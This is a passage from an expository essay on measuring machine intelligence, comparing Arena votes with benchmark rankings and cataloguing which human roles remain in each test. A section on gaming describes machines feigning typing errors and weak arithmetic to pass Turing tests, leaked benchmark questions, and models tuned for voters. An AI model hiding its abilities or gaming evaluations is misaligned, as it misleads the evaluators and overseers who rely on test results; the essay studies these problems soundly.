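| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The rank correlation is

1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. For the votes and the Artificial Analysis index, the squared differences add up to 14, so the correlation is 1 − 84/210, or 0.60. For the votes and LiveBench it is 0.49. The two performance rankings agree much more closely with each other, at 0.94.

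Adding two weaker models, Qwen3 32B and Ministral 8B, raises the correlation between votes and the Artificial Analysis index to 0.83, because the two rank last on both measures. Voters can evidently tell a weak model from a strong one, but they agree less with the benchmarks about which strong model is best. The original six models are too few for a firm conclusion, since about 12% of random orderings would reach a correlation of 0.60 or more.

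In Mitropolsky and colleagues' own test, models imitate and judge one another. Their scores correlate with the Artificial Analysis index at 0.97 across all nine models and at 0.89 among these six. An imitation test can thus rank models nearly the same way as a set of benchmarks when no people serve as judges or as the ones being imitated. One likely reason is that the machine judges asked about mathematics, science or logic far more often than human judges do. Strong machine judges also did better in longer conversations. Claude Opus 4.6 caught Gemini 3.1 Pro 40% of the time after one exchange and 90% after three or more, whereas human judges gained little from an extra ten minutes.

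Some of the disagreement between votes and benchmarks comes from style. In 2024 Arena's operators added the length and formatting of answers to the formula that turns votes into ratings. This let them estimate how often one model would beat another if their answers looked alike. Length had by far the largest effect of the features they tried. After the adjustment, the small model GPT-4o mini fell in the ranking and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. The adjustment can go too far, because longer answers sometimes contain more useful information.

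Votes can also differ from benchmark scores because visitors ask for things that benchmarks rarely cover, such as a tactful email. In that case the votes measure a real ability. Replacing the voters with language models would introduce a different bias. Mitropolsky and colleagues cite research showing that models can recognise their own answers and tend to prefer them.

### How each kind of test is gamed

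A machine can do better in a Turing test by hiding its abilities. Legg and Hutter complained that a machine had to pretend to be bad at arithmetic and fake typing errors, and that the most successful Loebner Prize programs focused on faking human fallibility. GPT-4.5's persona followed the same approach. Jones and Bergen chose the persona after trying five sets of instructions and seven language models. Their software also delayed each reply according to the length of the messages, so that fast replies wouldn't reveal the machine.

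Jones and Bergen argue that the persona doesn't invalidate a pass. They say that every program needs some instructions, and that simple tricks alone can't explain the result, because the machine has to seem more human than a real person who is also trying to seem human. This is a good defence of the claim that GPT-4.5 can pass for human, but it is less convincing for the claim that GPT-4.5 seems more human than people do, since nobody coached the human witnesses. Jones and Bergen accept that people might have done as well if given the same character to play.

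Judges may be able to resist these methods, but the evidence that they improve with experience is mixed. In 2023, people who knew more about language models or had played more games were better at detecting machines. The 2026 experiments found no consistent effect of knowledge or of games played.

The main danger in performance tests is that a system has seen the questions or practised on very similar ones. For ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize made three sets of 120 puzzles each, matched in difficulty. One is public, one is fully private, and one is semi-private, meaning that outside companies may see the puzzles when they run their models on them. ARC Prize also removed the kinds of puzzle that programs had solved in its 2020 contest, because a brute-force search might solve them.

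Comparing scores on matched sets can reveal some leaks. Suppose a model solves 60% of the public puzzles and 40% of the private ones. Chance would produce a gap that large only about once in 500 times, so the model has probably seen the public puzzles or something close to them. The comparison can't show whether a developer trained the model on millions of new puzzles in the same style, because that would raise the scores on all three sets.

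A tailored harness can raise a score without any leak. *ARC Prize 2025* describes a harness, built by the company Poetiq, that repeatedly generates and checks possible solutions. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54%, but also raised the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31. The higher score therefore measures the model and harness together.

Developers can also tailor a model to the voters. In April 2025 Meta entered a conversation-tuned version of Llama 4 Maverick on Arena, where it ranked second. The publicly released version later ranked 32nd.

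Feigned mistakes make a machine look less able than it is, so failing an imitation test is poor evidence of low ability. A high score on an old public benchmark is also poor evidence of high ability, because leaked questions can inflate it.

New questions are the best protection against developers preparing for either kind of test. *The Flawed Turing Test*, a forum post, recommends varied versions of Turing's game that the machines' designers haven't seen. Live judges provide some variety, but most make small talk, which developers can easily prepare for. Jones and Bergen have also published all their conversations, so a developer could train a model on the replies that convinced judges.

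Hernández-Orallo makes the same argument about performance tests, where benchmarks become too easy and their replacements leak into training data. C-test ONE can generate new questions on demand, which protects it from leaked questions, but systems can still practice extensively on sequences.

### The human references that remain

The table below shows which of the five human roles remain in each measure. The norm group here includes people whose results determine which tasks a test keeps. "Partly" means people play the role only indirectly or in part of the test. For example, reviewers' ratings helped determine which games AI GameStore included.

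People still influence the measures that have a row of dashes. Somebody has to choose the reference machine for universal intelligence and the programming language for AIQ, and C-test ONE relies on models that learned from human writing. Of these measures, researchers have tried C-test ONE and the machine imitation test on recent language models. The others are definitions, or tests that researchers have used on people or simpler programs.

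| Measure | Judge | Model to imitate | Task writers | Norm group | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing test | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Yes |
| Arena votes | Yes | – | Yes | – | – |
| Inverse Turing Bench | – | – | Yes | – | – |
| Machine imitation test (Mitropolsky and colleagues) | – | – | – | – | – |
| Universal intelligence | – | – | – | – | – |
| AIQ | – | – | – | – | – |
| Anytime test, as designed | – | – | – | – | – |
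| anYnt prototype, trial with people | – | – | Partly | – | Yes |
| Choi's intelligence density | – | – | – | – | – |
| C-test and C-test ONE | – | – | – | – | – |
| SuperARC | – | – | Partly | – | – |
| Log-perplexity | – | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| IQ tests | – | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 | – | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Humanity's First Exam | – | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI GameStore | – | – | Yes | Partly | Yes |
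| DeepMind's ten faculties (proposal) | – | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hendrycks and colleagues' ten abilities | Partly | – | Yes | – | Partly |
| Perception Test and Animal-AI | – | – | Yes | – | Yes |
| Epoch's index | – | – | Yes | – | – |
| Ratings of what questions demand | – | – | Yes | – | – |
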